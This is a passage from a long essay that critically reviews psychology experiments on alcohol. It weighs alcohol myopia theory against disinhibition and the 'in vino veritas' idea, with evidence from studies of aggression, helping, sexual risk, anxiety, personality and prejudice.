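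The replication was also only partly independent. Gallagher worked at a different university, but her supervisor, Parrott, had often published with Giancola, and Gallagher used a similar distraction and the same version of the shock task.

A test from outside this group had the opposite result. *An attention allocation model for the effects of alcohol on aggression* (1992), a thesis from Virginia Tech, describes an experiment in which an actor provoked 64 male students, some of whom were then distracted. The results suggested that the distracted drinkers were the most aggressive and the undistracted drinkers the least.

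This result may have been chance, since the study had only 64 men. The distraction may also have been too demanding, like the eight items in Giancola and Corman's second study. But that explanation is circular unless researchers measure beforehand how much each distraction slows sober people down.

### Anxiety and excitement

Worry can also occupy a drinker's attention. Phillips and Giancola gave alcohol or a placebo to 80 men and told half of each group that they would have to make a speech on camera about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. The men then played the shock game. *Experimentally induced anxiety attenuates alcohol-related aggression in men* (2008) reports that the threat of the speech reduced the drinkers' aggression to the level of the placebo groups.

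According to alcohol myopia theory, the speech worked as a distraction. Phillips had begun with a different idea, that alcohol makes people aggressive by reducing their fear of the consequences. On that view, the speech restored some of the fear that alcohol had removed. The drinkers' aggression fell to the placebo level and no further, which fits both explanations. The experiment might have distinguished between them if some of the men had been worried about their opponent instead of the speech. Fear of the opponent should also restrain a drinker if fear is what matters, but if attention is what matters, it might keep him thinking about the fight.

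Excitement is another possible cause. Gallagher reviews evidence that drinkers are most aggressive while their blood alcohol is still rising, when alcohol acts as a stimulant. Phillips describes a 2003 experiment in which drinkers had faster heartbeats and also gave stronger shocks. Alcohol myopia theory can accommodate greater aggression while blood alcohol is rising if attention is also narrower then. Otherwise, under the theory, two men with the same blood alcohol should behave alike whether they are getting drunk or sobering up.

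### Reminders to hold back

A distraction only draws drinkers' attention away from the provocation. The theory also predicts that a salient reason for restraint will make drinkers less aggressive, but fewer experiments have tested this.

Offering drunk people money to restrain themselves seems to make them less aggressive. Phillips describes a 1998 experiment by Peter Hoaken and colleagues with people who had scored well on tests of planning and self-control. The researchers expected sober participants to hold back in return for payment and drunk ones to be unable to. Alcohol increased aggression as usual when no money was offered, but the offer made drunk participants significantly less aggressive. They could evidently still restrain themselves when they had a clear and immediate reason, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alcohol simply disables restraint. People with poorer self-control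 might not have been able to do this.

Gallagher's (2014) dissertation, *An Ecologically-Valid Intervention for Men's Alcohol-Related Aggression Toward Women*, reports later work in which the reminder was part of the room. As Parrott describes it, heavy-drinking men sat facing two large mirrors and a television that showed live video of themselves. Their drinks stood on a coaster that read "What does my behavior say about me?" Drunk men in this room were less aggressive than drunk men in a plain one. A further analysis found the effect only in men with traits that suggest they are open to thinking about themselves.

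This is closer to a proper test of the theory, because the cue favours restraint and the researchers chose it beforehand. But mirrors should also encourage restraint if Hull is right about self-awareness, and Ito and colleagues had already found that alcohol had a smaller effect when people's attention was on themselves. A warning unrelated to the self, such as a notice that the opponent had a heart condition, would separate the two explanations better.

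Noel and colleagues (2009) found that inhibiting cues did not reduce acceptance of sexual aggression, a less encouraging result for the theory. Its defenders can reply that the cues were too faint to compete with the sexual ones. They may be right, since the theory doesn't imply that every reminder will work. But the reply is circular if the only evidence that a cue was faint is that it failed. A fair test would have sober people rate how noticeable several cues are, and then try each cue on drinkers. The theory predicts that the weakest cues will do nothing and that the strongest will make drinkers more restrained than sober people. If even the strongest cues failed, defenders could no longer attribute the failure to faint cues.

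### Violence between partners

Giving shocks in a laboratory differs from fighting at home, where the two people have a history and may both be drunk. Quigley and colleagues followed 280 couples in New York State for three years. At the start, they asked about self-control and symptoms of alcohol dependence, and each year they asked whether either partner had slapped or otherwise attacked the other.

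The researchers had expected heavy drinking to be most dangerous in people with little self-control, but they found that people who combined more drinking problems with high self-control were more likely to be violent. Inhibition conflict is one possible explanation, because someone who normally keeps their temper has a lot of restraint for alcohol to weaken, whereas someone with little self-control may lash out drunk or sober. The same reasoning would also fit simple disinhibition, and someone who believes in unmasking could say that drink released anger these people usually hid.

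The study cannot show which of these explanations is right, because the researchers measured people's general problems with drink, not whether they were drunk during the attacks. The finding also conflicts with experiments that Quigley and colleagues cite, in which alcohol increased aggression most in people who were poor at planning and controlling their attention.

Sprunger tried to use the theory as a treatment. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Attention-based Intervention for Alcohol-facilitated Intimate Partner Aggression*, he trained 28 couples, each with a recent history of heavy drinking and minor violence, to direct their attention away from aggressive cues. He reasoned that if people learn to notice something peaceful, alcohol should strengthen that habit too. But a trial this small could reliably detect only a large benefit.

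## Can drink make people more helpful, more careful or more anxious?

Alcohol myopia theory covers more than aggression. If drinkers follow the most salient cue, a pressing request should make them more helpful, and a vivid warning should make them more careful than they would be sober. A worry should trouble them more if nothing distracts them from it. The predictions about warnings and worries are more useful, because simple disinhibition gives no reason to expect either effect.

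### Saying yes to a dull task

In "The helpful drunkard" (1985), Steele, Critchlow and Liu reported two experiments. They asked people to help with a task they disliked, and put either strong or weak pressure on them to agree. Strong pressure puts people in inhibition conflict, while weak pressure gives them little reason to agree.

Drinkers helped more than sober people when the pressure was strong, but not when it was weak. The researchers concluded that beliefs about alcohol could not explain the difference.

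The result shows that alcohol's effects are not all antisocial, but it does not distinguish alcohol myopia from simple disinhibition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pressing request has a force of 8, a feeble one 2, and the dullness of the task 7. If drink halves the force of the dullness, the balance in favour of helping rises from +1 to +4.5 after the pressing request, but only from −5 to −1.5 after the feeble one, so the drinker still refuses the feeble request. Simple disinhibition therefore predicts the same pattern as alcohol myopia. To separate the theories, the researchers would have had to make the dullness more salient than the request, for instance by leaving a tall pile of unfinished forms on the table.

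A kind person should respond to a mild request too, at least sometimes. This makes it harder to argue, as a believer in unmasking could, that the wine had released a kindness that laziness usually holds back. "Helpful" may also be too flattering a word, because a person who cannot keep his reasons for refusing in mind will give in to pressure, and might agree just as readily to lend money to a swindler.

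### Dropped mouthpieces in an Amsterdam bar

People help less often and take longer to start when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. In *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* (2016), van Bommel, van Prooijen and colleagues went to four bars in Amsterdam to test whether drink weakens this effect. They reasoned that someone in trouble stands out more than onlookers who do nothing, so drinkers should pay less attention to the onlookers.

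Each of 120 visitors sat down at a secluded table, which was either empty or occupied by two men filling in questionnaires. The experimenter then knocked over a canister of 20 breathalyser mouthpieces and slowly began to pick them up. The two men, who worked for the researchers, looked up and went back to their questionnaires. An observer across the room timed how long the visitor took to start helping.

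Seventy-four per cent of visitors helped when there were no onlookers, compared with 58 per cent when there were, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those who helped in front of onlookers also picked up about three fewer mouthpieces than those who helped without them. Drink made no detectable difference to either result.

Drink did change how onlookers affected helpers' speed. With onlookers present, helpers who had drunk more started about a second and a half sooner, while relatively sober helpers started about a second and a half later, although the delay among the relatively sober was not quite significant.

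This is weak support for the theory. If drinkers had hardly noticed the onlookers, the onlookers should not have reduced their helping. But as far as the researchers could tell, onlookers affected drinkers as much as anyone else. The visitors had also chosen how much to drink, and their average blood alcohol concentration was only 0.02 per cent. Van Bommel and colleagues did not vary how noticeable the accident or the onlookers were. They acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of narrowed attention from that of disinhibition, or from that of knowing one can blame the drink if the help is unwelcome.

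### Seven hundred and twenty strangers

In a much larger experiment on friendliness in 2012, the psychologist Michael Sayette and his colleagues put 720 strangers into groups of three. Each group drank alcohol, a placebo or a drink they knew was alcohol-free, and talked for 36 minutes while cameras recorded their faces. Researchers have since used the same sample to study drinkers' personalities.

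The people who drank alcohol smiled more, and all three members of a group were more likely to smile at the same time. They also reported feeling closer to one another. The researchers assigned the drinks, and the sample was about ten times the usual size, so this is strong evidence that alcohol itself makes strangers friendlier.

The reason is less clear. Drink may have released a general sociability that shyness normally holds back, though not a long-standing affection for these particular people, whom the drinkers had just met. Another explanation, from alcohol myopia theory, is that the friendly faces at the table were more salient than the fear of making a bad impression. Sayette and his colleagues did not vary how friendly the strangers were, so their experiment cannot decide between these explanations. If they had planted a sour, dismissive stranger in half the groups, then under alcohol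 myopia theory drinkers would have liked that person even less than sober people did.

### When drinkers are less kind

Other researchers have found that drink makes people less willing to help. Dolan (2026), in *A moderate dose of beer reduces your willingness to help others*, describes an experiment by Isabelle Cristina Baltariu and colleagues, who randomly assigned 66 people to drink either strong or non-alcoholic beer. Before and after drinking, participants read about people in severe physical or emotional pain and rated how willing they would be to help, from 0 to 100.

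Alcohol made people less willing to help, but only those whose usual drinking was low-risk. It had no reliable effect when the person in the story was in little pain. The researchers also found no reliable evidence that it made participants worse at reading emotions in video clips.

This result is hard to explain with alcohol myopia theory. Severe pain is a salient reason to help, and moving a slider takes almost no effort, so participants should have had little inhibition for alcohol to weaken and no reason to become less willing to help. A defender of the theory could say that a written story is not vivid enough to hold a drunk person's attention, but the researchers did not measure whether it did.

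However, the evidence is fairly limited, because the finding depends on dividing 66 people by their drinking habits as well as by what they drank that day. The heavier drinkers may also have been less willing to help even when sober, which would leave less willingness for alcohol to reduce. An earlier survey of 520 people by the same group, *Associations between alcohol consumption and empathy in a non-clinical sample*, found that people who reported more hazardous drinking were less willing to help others in pain.

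Drinkers may also feel closer to people without understanding them better. PsyPost's *Study finds heavy drinking creates a blind spot for angry expressions* describes an experiment in which Lakshmi Kumar and colleagues gave 156 heavy drinkers alcohol or a placebo in groups of three. According to Dolan, alcohol made people feel more connected to their companions but worse at recognising anger. If that is right, some of the warmth drinkers feel may come from missing signs of displeasure. In *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, a high dose led people to feel more positive about sad faces and more negative about happy ones, but these changes were unrelated to their moral choices.

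Claremont Graduate University's *Why Does Alcohol Turn People Into Jerks* describes an experiment in which Paul Zak and colleagues tested the generosity of 128 people with a money-sharing task. Zak thought disinhibited people should tend to be generous, but moderate drinking reduced cooperation and increased physical signs of stress.

The title "Alcohol Unleashes Homo Economicus by Inhibiting Cooperation" suggests that drinking reveals a calculating self-interest that was already there. Alcohol myopia theory can also explain the result, because the money in front of a player is concrete and the benefits of cooperating are abstract. Neither explanation is worth much without an experiment that makes the other players more salient and tests whether drinkers become more generous.

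Experiments on sexual aggression are harder for the unmasking account to explain. Newswise's *Stopping sexual aggression* describes one in which 74 men filled in a questionnaire about their intention to help strangers, and researchers later tested whether they would step in when they witnessed sexual aggression. *Effects of Acute Alcohol Intoxication on Bystander Decision Making and Intervention Behavior*, a thesis on the same question, concludes that alcohol made men who were willing to intervene less likely to do so. These men had stated their intention to help while sober, and alcohol masked it, in the sense used for dispositions, by keeping it from showing.

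Expectancy does not easily explain these results either. In *Getting by With a Little Help from Bystanders* (2025), researchers placed either alcohol or water bottles in view of students who had a chance to help someone, and the type of bottle made no difference. But seeing a bottle is a much weaker cue than believing that one is drunk.

The experiments on helping and bonding differ so much in design that their conflicting results are not surprising.

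| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Who chose what people drank | Did the researchers vary the salient cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steele, Critchlow and Liu | Help with a disliked task | The researchers | Partly: they varied the pressure to help |
| Van Bommel and colleagues | Mouthpieces picked up, and speed | The visitors | No: they varied whether onlookers were there |
| Sayette and colleagues | Smiles and reported closeness | The researchers | No |
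| Baltariu and colleagues | Stated willingness to help | The researchers | No: they varied how much pain the story described |

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that drink brings out the same selfishness, or the same kindness, in everyone. But none of them shows that salience determines whether a drinker will be kind or selfish.

### A warning stamped on the hand

The experiments on sexual risk test the theory more directly, because the researchers chose the cues. MacDonald and colleagues ran four studies of people's intentions to have sex without a condom. Drinkers were more willing than sober people when the cues were impelling, such as Sevincer and Oettingen's example of a partner who seems trustworthy. In the first three studies, drinkers and sober people were equally cautious when the inhibiting cue was subtle. In the fourth, the inhibiting cue was strong, and drinkers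 were more cautious than sober people.

Salon (2000) describes one of the studies, conducted in a bar. Patrons had a hand stamp of "AIDS Kills", "Safe Sex" or a happy face. They took a breath test, read about a sexual encounter and answered questions about what they would do. Tara MacDonald told Salon that drunk people with the happy-face stamp were more likely than sober people to intend to have unsafe sex, but drunk people with the "AIDS Kills" stamp were half as likely as sober people to intend to have sex without a condom.

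Simple disinhibition cannot explain this kind of reversal, which is like the fall from +1 to −3 in the earlier worked example. The three studies with subtle cues found only that drunk and sober participants were equally cautious, so the case against simple disinhibition depends heavily on the study with the strong cue.

The reversal is also hard to explain as unmasking, because drink would need to uncover hidden recklessness in people with one stamp and caution in people with another. Ordinary beliefs about alcohol don't explain it well either, since people generally expect drink to make them less careful. Some patrons may have known they were drunk and answered cautiously to compensate, but those with a happy-face stamp had the same reason to do that.

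Researchers in a bar can choose each patron's stamp but not how much they drink, and heavy drinkers may differ from others in their attitudes to sex. If the stamps were unrelated to how much people drank, this difference alone could not explain why heavy drinkers were more reckless with one stamp and more careful with another. It could do so only if heavy drinkers also react differently to warnings when sober.

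A larger problem is that the participants only said what they would do. Someone holding a questionnaire in a bar, with a warning stamped on his hand, can easily guess what the researchers are interested in. Two hours later, in a dark bedroom, he may not see the stamp, and according to the theory his partner will hold far more of his attention. University of Waterloo's *Breaking the link between alcohol and bad decisions*, which reports on the work of MacDonald's colleague Mark Zanna, raises the possibility of writing "You'll Be Sorry" on a napkin near the wine. This might help, but only if the person still notices the napkin when he has to decide.

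### Driving home, if it isn't far

MacDonald, Zanna and Fong had already studied drink-driving in 1995. They asked sober and drunk people about their attitudes and intentions. Some people answered a plain question about driving after drinking, while others answered one that included a condition that made driving more tempting, such as having only a short distance to go.

Drunk and sober people were equally opposed to drink-driving when the question was plain, but drunk people were less opposed when it included a tempting condition. For example, if the drive is short, a drunk person may think only about that, while a sober person may also think that a short drive can still kill someone.

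If drink revealed a secret indifference to road safety, or simply weakened restraint, it should have changed the answers to the plain question too. But nearly everyone disapproves of drink-driving when asked directly, so a small loss of restraint might not show. The studies also found no reversal, since drinkers were never more careful than sober people. They are better evidence about surveys and campaigns, which usually ask the plain question. A man who sincerely says on Monday that he would never drive drunk may not be picturing Saturday night, when his car is outside and his house is a mile away.

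### Who takes more sexual risks when drunk?

Despite the hand-stamp findings, alcohol usually makes people less cautious about sex. Berry and Johnson (2018) reviewed experiments in which researchers gave people alcohol or other drugs, and concluded that alcohol itself contributes to risky sexual decisions. Expectancies, arousal and having to wait for a condom made the effect worse. *Impact of Acute Alcohol Consumption on Sexuality* (2024) also lists sexual risk-taking among the effects with reliable evidence.

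This does not contradict the theory, since arousal is usually the more salient cue. *Alcohol's effects on sexual decision making* describes an experiment that measured attention as well as intentions. Sixty-one people drank either soft drinks or enough alcohol for a target alcohol concentration of 0.10 per cent, then worked through a decision about sex. The drinkers paid more attention to impelling cues, and this statistically accounted for their greater willingness to take risks. Their existing views about unprotected sex also affected which cues were salient. This is the right kind of evidence, but the statistical link does not prove whether the attention or the willingness came first, because people who have already decided to take a risk may look for reasons in its favour.

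*The Effect of Alcohol and Sexual Arousal* reports a result less favourable to the theory. Alcohol reduced people's intentions to use a condom, but arousal made no difference, whether they were drunk or sober. If arousal is an impelling cue, it should have affected the drinkers more. The sample was small, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

The same experiment also tested a version of "in vino veritas". The researchers measured people's stated attitudes to condoms and their implicit attitudes, which are quick associations that people may not report. If alcohol reveals what people usually hide, implicit attitudes should predict their intentions better when they are drunk. The researchers found no significant evidence of this. Alcohol did weaken the link between stated attitudes and intentions, so drunk people's intentions were a poorer guide to their considered opinions.

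Outside the laboratory, the average link between drinking and sex without a condom is modest. *Relationship Between Alcohol Consumption and Risky Sexual Behaviors Among Adolescents*, a meta-analysis of 29 articles covering about 137,000 adolescents and young adults, found that the odds of not using a condom were 23 per cent higher among those who drank. Results differed greatly between studies. People who drink may also take more risks in general, so alcohol may not have caused the whole difference.

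Inhibition conflict may explain some of this variation. Gleason (2025), in *A Mixed-Methods Examination of The Relationship Between Alcohol Intoxication and Sexual Risk*, describes the prediction that alcohol affects whether people have sex only when desire and worry are both strong, in which case "only the drunk people have sex".

Gleason tested the idea in a survey of 464 men who have sex with men, who described 1,049 sexual encounters. Drinking had no consistent link with sexual risk across the whole sample, but it was linked to risk among men who were not taking PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection, and among men with HIV whose treatment had not made the virus undetectable. These men had more reason to worry, so they had more restraint for alcohol to weaken. Among the men not taking PrEP, the link was stronger in those who both sought sexual excitement and worried about infection.

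The survey supports the idea of conflict but, like Steele and Southwick's meta-analysis, cannot separate alcohol myopia from simple disinhibition. The analysis of excitement and worry was also exploratory, so another researcher should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

Gleason and colleagues' interviews with 26 of the men suggest that the partner matters too. Nine said they considered new partners riskier than familiar ones. One of them usually skipped condoms with men he knew, but with a new partner his choice depended on how drunk he was. Another man, who was not worried about infections, said that "the alcohol's not going to change what I like". He may well be right. Even when sober, he was open about preferring sex without condoms, so this was not a hidden preference that drinking revealed.

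### Waiting to give a speech

Many people drink to calm their nerves. According to alcohol myopia theory, this should work only if they also have something else to think about. Steele and Josephs tested this in 1988 and again in 1990 by telling people they would soon have to give a speech. Some participants rated art slides while they waited, and others had nothing to distract them.

Drinkers who were distracted by rating slides were less anxious than sober people. Without a distraction, drinkers became more anxious than sober people, according to Sevincer, Oettingen and Lerner's (2012) summary of the 1990 work. PsyBlog's *What Alcohol Does to Your Mind* reports the same increase in the 1988 experiment and calls it the opposite of received wisdom.

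Drinkers were more anxious than sober participants in one condition and less anxious in the other. Expectancy doesn't easily explain this, since people who believe that drink relaxes them should have been calmer with or without the slides.

Sayette's theory of appraisal, in which drinkers fail to grasp how bad a threat is, also does not explain why drinkers who looked at slides became less anxious while those without slides became more anxious. Both groups had received the same bad news. Appraisal may still affect how much alcohol calms people overall.

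Greater honesty doesn't explain why only the drinkers without slides reported more anxiety. Sober people often hide their anxiety, so a believer in "in vino veritas" might say that drink just made people more candid about it. But the drinkers with slides should then have been just as candid and reported more anxiety too.

Self-reports are less of a problem here than in the studies of condoms. People who intend to use a condom may not do so, whereas a person's report of feeling anxious is fairly direct evidence of anxiety. Participants also expected to give the speech themselves, rather than responding to a story about someone else. The experiments on anxiety are therefore in some ways better evidence than the more famous experiments with hand stamps.

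They also explain why a woman who has just lost her job may feel better after three glasses of wine at a noisy party, and worse after three glasses alone in her kitchen. She is unhappy about the job in both places, but at the party she has less attention left for it. It would be odd to say that either setting revealed her true mood.

### How much do the reversals prove?

Researchers have reported reversals in aggression and commitment to goals, as well as in anxiety and condom use, and Wagner and colleagues found them in gambling. Chance is unlikely to have produced all of these.

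Alcohol may also affect how people explain what others do. Sevincer and Oettingen cite work showing that drinkers exaggerate the role of either a person's character or the situation in causing his behaviour, whichever is more salient. If the guests at the birthday dinner had also been drinking, their opinions about why the mild man insulted his friend may have depended partly on what they noticed.

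But these experiments tested different behaviours rather than repeating one another. Testing an idea in a new setting is useful if it works, but if it fails, the researchers can blame the setting and may never publish the result. The closest repetition of the experiment on distraction and aggression did not clearly reproduce the fall in aggression below the sober level. The best-known reversals in anxiety and condom use come from the theory's originators and from MacDonald's group, who designed their studies to test it. The Hamburg researchers who studied goals and gambling are a separate group, but they also set out to support the theory.

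Sample size is another weakness. Researchers need about 140 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, and few alcohol experiments other than Sayette's come close. Small experiments miss real effects, and those that reach significance tend to exaggerate them. So the direction of the reversals is more trustworthy than their size, and I would not rely on the claim that a stamp halves the number of drunk people who intend to take a risk.

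Together, the reversals make it unlikely that disinhibition alone explains drunken behaviour. They are weaker evidence that narrowed attention is the cause, because most of the researchers changed the cue without measuring drinkers' attention.

In a better test, researchers could randomly give several hundred people alcohol or a placebo, and show them either a tempting cue or a warning that sober people had already rated as equally noticeable. At the end of the evening, participants could choose between a free taxi home and a small cash payment, which would measure a real decision about safety without putting anyone in danger. If drinkers took the taxi more often than the placebo group after seeing the warning, and less often after seeing the tempting cue, the evidence for the reversal would no longer depend on what people say they would do.

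## Do people show hidden traits, attitudes or wishes when drunk?

The best argument for the unmasking account is that people who drink the same amount in the same room do not all behave alike. Another guest at the birthday dinner might have drunk six glasses of wine, heard the same joke about his own job and laughed. If both men drank the same amount and heard the same joke, the difference in their reactions must come from the men themselves, and the mild man may have a trait, attitude or wish that he normally hides.

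Psychologists can test this by measuring people's traits, attitudes and wishes separately from how they act when drunk. If drink reveals what people hide, their actions should match these measures more closely when they are drunk than when they are sober. Some evidence exists on this and the other questions in the earlier table of predictions, though much of it comes from small experiments.

### Angry drinkers

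People who think alcohol unmasks hidden traits can cite experiments on anger. In *The influence of trait anger on the alcohol-aggression relation* (2002), Peter Giancola measured trait anger, a tendency to become angry often and intensely, in 111 men and 93 women. They drank alcohol or a placebo, then played Taylor's shock game against an invented opponent who provoked them mildly or strongly. People with high trait anger gave stronger shocks in general. Alcohol was also more likely to increase aggression in them than in people with low trait anger, particularly among men.

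*Irritability, acute alcohol consumption and aggressive behavior in men and women* describes the same procedure with the same numbers of men and women. The two papers probably concern the same people, so they are best counted as one experiment. Giancola also tested 300 other drinkers, half of them women. According to Innovations Report's *Not all forms of anger lead to alcohol-related aggression*, the researchers split trait anger into three components. Alcohol-related aggression was greater in men who scored high on the behavioural and cognitive components (roughly, acting on anger and thinking angry thoughts). In women, only the behavioural component was linked to greater alcohol-related aggression.

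Alcohol seems to make some people aggressive and not others, and a questionnaire can partly predict which people. *Antisocial Personality Disorder, Alcohol, and Aggression*, a review of the laboratory evidence, also suggests that personality explains much of the variation. This matches what the unmasking account predicted for the table's question about prior traits.

The other accounts can explain it too, because trait anger is largely a tendency to react to provocation. An insult is a strong impelling cue for an irritable man and a weak one for a placid man. If alcohol weakens both men's restraint equally, the irritable man may retaliate harder while the placid man still does nothing. An experimenter would then find that alcohol made only the irritable man more aggressive, even if he felt no anger before the insult.

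Psychologists disagree about how traits and provocation combine. In one model, aggressive and unaggressive people differ most under moderate provocation and hardly at all when provocation is absent or severe. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* objects that in all three studies by the model's proponents, aggressive people reported more anger even under strong provocation. But it accepts that the trait probably makes little difference without provocation.

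To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to give angry people alcohol and a pleasant opponent. If drink releases anger a man already has, he should sometimes attack an opponent who has done nothing to him. Giancola's study did not test this, because the opponent gave shocks even when the provocation was mild. Provocation also had a stronger effect on aggression than anything else he studied. The earlier experiments on distraction are also hard for the unmasking account to explain, because drunk men became less aggressive when they had something to memorise, and a memory task does not change anyone's personality.

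Innovations Report's *Why men with high levels of anger and low anger control* describes research by Giancola that supports a better objection. High trait anger did not guarantee aggression after drinking, and a poor ability to control the outward expression of anger played a key part. If drinking revealed hidden anger, the people who get furious but keep it to themselves should change the most, because they have the most to reveal. Men with poor control, by contrast, presumably lose their tempers when sober too, so their friends would learn little from seeing them drunk.

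This question isn't settled. The three-year study of couples in New York found more violence among people who had both drinking problems and *high* self-control, but it did not record whether they were drunk when they were violent.

A trait can also predict drunken aggression without being a hidden wish to hurt anyone. In an Ohio State University press release, Jeff Grabmeier describes an experiment in which alcohol significantly increased aggression in people who focus on the present but had little effect on people who focus on the future. Alcohol myopia theory can explain this result if people who habitually think about consequences still do so after a few drinks. However, the theory could also have explained the opposite result, since people who think about the future have more restraint for alcohol to weaken.

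*Effects of acute alcohol consumption on emotion recognition* tested a version of the idea that aggressive people see more hostility around them when drunk. It showed faces to drinkers with high or low trait aggression and found no clear evidence that alcohol affected the two groups' reading of emotions differently. The experiment had fewer than 90 participants, so it could have missed a small difference.

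### Does drink show what someone is like?

Many people say that a friend becomes "a different person" after a few drinks, and others say the drunk friend is the real one. To test such claims, psychologists usually measure five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. In earlier studies by the psychologist Rachel Winograd, people reliably reported that their personalities changed when they drank. But these studies relied on self-assessment, and experimental evidence was lacking.

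For *An Experimental Investigation of Drunk Personality Using Self and Observer Reports*, Winograd and colleagues brought 156 people into the laboratory in groups of friends. Two weeks earlier, the participants had described their typical sober and drunk personalities. In the laboratory, half of them drank alcohol, and the groups then did activities designed to bring out different traits. Between five and 17 trained raters judged each person from video recordings.

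According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personality May Change When You Drink, But Less Than You Think*, the drinks were meant to produce a blood alcohol concentration of about 0.09 per cent, and the activities included logic puzzles and discussion questions. The drinkers reported changes in all five traits, feeling more extraverted and emotionally stable but less conscientious, agreeable and open to experience. The raters reliably saw a difference only in extraversion, rating drinkers as more sociable, assertive and active than sober participants.

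Winograd thinks both groups may have been right, because a drinker can feel calmer without looking calmer. She acknowledges that expectations may also have contributed. For example, someone who has recently written that drinking makes her careless may notice herself being careless, or may report carelessness she did not notice.

It is unclear how reliable even the self-reports are. *Alcohol and morality* (Paruzel-Czachura, Pypno and Sorokowski, 2023) cites research by the same team in which a strong drink did not change how people rated themselves on the same five traits or on aggressiveness. The difference may lie in how people understood the questions, since someone can feel unusually outgoing this evening and still describe herself as a shy person.

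If drink revealed each person's true character, it should change people in different directions, depending on what they hide. Someone who only pretends to be easygoing should become more disagreeable, for example, and someone who only pretends to be tough should become gentler. If drinkers in general become more extraverted, a simpler explanation is that alcohol makes people livelier. The average could still hide cases in which drink reveals someone's character, so researchers also need to know whether people's characters are easier to judge when they are drunk.

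Orehek, Human and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Expression While Drinking Alcohol*, studied this in the 720 strangers from Sayette's experiment on friendliness. Observers formed an impression of each person from a short sample of behaviour, a method called "thin-slicing". Alcohol made the impressions more favourable but no more accurate.

This is fairly strong evidence against the popular version of the proverb. If wine showed what people are like, observers should have judged the drinkers more accurately than the sober participants. The unmasking account fails here on the table's question about private measures, in an experiment much larger than most. The result is weaker evidence about secrets, because a man can be open about being shy and disorganised and still hide the fact that he despises his friend. Broad personality traits may be so easy to see in sober people that drink reveals little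 more.

### Prejudice after a few drinks

People have a stronger reason to hide racial prejudice, so it is a better test of the unmasking account. In 2006, police arrested the actor Mel Gibson for drunk driving, and he shouted ethnic slurs at a Jewish officer. He later said that he had been drunk and was not prejudiced. *Intoxicated prejudice* (Loersch, Bartholow and colleagues, 2015) mentions the case as an example of a common excuse and reports an experiment that bears on whether such excuses are credible.

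The researchers randomly assigned 53 non-Black participants to drink alcohol, a placebo or plain tonic water. The participants then took a version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and names. In some rounds, one key meant "Black or disliked" and the other "White or liked", and in other rounds the pairing was reversed. Sorting faster in the first kind of round gives a higher score for automatic bias against Black people. About 15 minutes later, participants answered direct questions about their negative feelings towards Black Americans and interracial couples, and about how often they had behaved badly towards either group.

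| | Alcohol (18 people) | Placebo (15 people) | Tonic water (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average automatic bias (0 means none) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Average stated prejudice (from 1 to 9) | 1.96 | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.55 | 0.03 | Below 0.01 |

Alcohol did not significantly change average automatic bias or average stated prejudice, but it changed how the two were related. Drinkers with more automatic bias also tended to admit to more prejudice, whereas automatic bias barely predicted stated prejudice among people who had drunk no alcohol.

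Of all the laboratory results on alcohol and attitudes, this one looks most like "in vino veritas". Someone who believes that alcohol reveals hidden attitudes would say that the sober participants censored their answers and the drinkers did not bother to. Loersch and colleagues think that people who blame alcohol for a prejudiced remark are partly right, because it did change their behaviour. But they doubt that alcohol makes anyone more prejudiced, and suggest that drinkers rely more on whatever evaluation comes to mind first.

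The averages fit this second explanation better than simple candour. Most participants had some automatic bias, so if alcohol stopped people from hiding it, the drinkers should have admitted to more prejudice on average than the sober participants. They admitted to about the same amount. Loersch and colleagues argue that alcohol amplifies positive evaluations as well as negative ones, so drinkers with favourable associations may express more favourable attitudes than they would sober. But the experiment had only 18 drinkers, so it could have missed a moderate rise in the average.

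Participants reported how they felt about a group and how often they had treated its members badly. The second question requires remembering actual events. The two answers had a correlation of 0.84 among the drinkers, 0.41 among those who drank tonic water and 0.03 in the placebo group. The drinkers seem to have answered both questions from the same general feeling. If so, the sober participants may have been thinking more about their answers rather than hiding the truth.

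The experiment has several other weaknesses as a test of hidden attitudes. A correlation of 0.55 in 18 people is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.8. Everyone took the automatic test before the direct questions, so the test may have brought racial associations to mind. And because the drinkers were drunk during both parts, the experiment can't show whether their drunken statements matched attitudes measured when they were sober. To test the unmasking account properly, researchers would have to give people the automatic test a few weeks before they drink.

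Other experiments make it more plausible that alcohol mainly affects people's control over their responses. In 2006, Bruce Bartholow, Cheryl Dickter and Marc Sestir studied separately whether stereotypes come to mind and whether people can keep them from affecting their responses. Alcohol did not consistently make negative stereotypes come to mind more easily, but it weakened people's control over race bias. Loersch and colleagues also cite an experiment in which drinkers who had just seen a Black man's face more often mistook a harmless object for a gun.

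A person who makes a mistake about a gun really does misidentify the object, and would probably be horrified to learn of the mistake. The error can have terrible consequences, but it is not a wish or an opinion. These results fit simple disinhibition well, and they fit alcohol myopia theory if the stereotype comes to mind more readily than the reasons to distrust it. They support unmasking only if the stereotype counts as something the person wanted to express.

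Drink may sometimes improve relations between people of different races. Loersch and colleagues cite work by Catharine Fairbairn, Sayette and others on the emotions white drinkers showed in racially mixed groups as evidence that alcohol can make behaviour more positive. If drink mostly revealed concealed hostility, it should have made these meetings worse.

The closer link between automatic and stated attitudes may not extend to other subjects either. In the condom experiment described earlier, implicit attitudes did not predict intentions significantly better when people were drunk.

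### Is an automatic association a motive?

Whether Loersch and colleagues' drinkers revealed anything depends partly on what an automatic association is. In *Impulsive versus reflective influences on health behavior*, Hofmann, Friese and Wiers explain how associations become impulses. If someone often eats crisps and enjoys them, the idea of crisps becomes linked in her memory with pleasure and with the movement of putting them in her mouth. When she is hungry and sees a bag at a party, the link can produce an urge to eat. An impulse in their sense is aimed at something specific, involves strong pleasure or displeasure, and usually includes a tendency to act.

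An impulse of this kind is a motive. The account also fits a separate 2008 experiment by Hofmann and Malte Friese, in which alcohol strengthened the link between people's automatic liking for a food and how much of it they ate. The unmasking account is right in the limited sense that the liking existed before the drink and helped to cause the eating.

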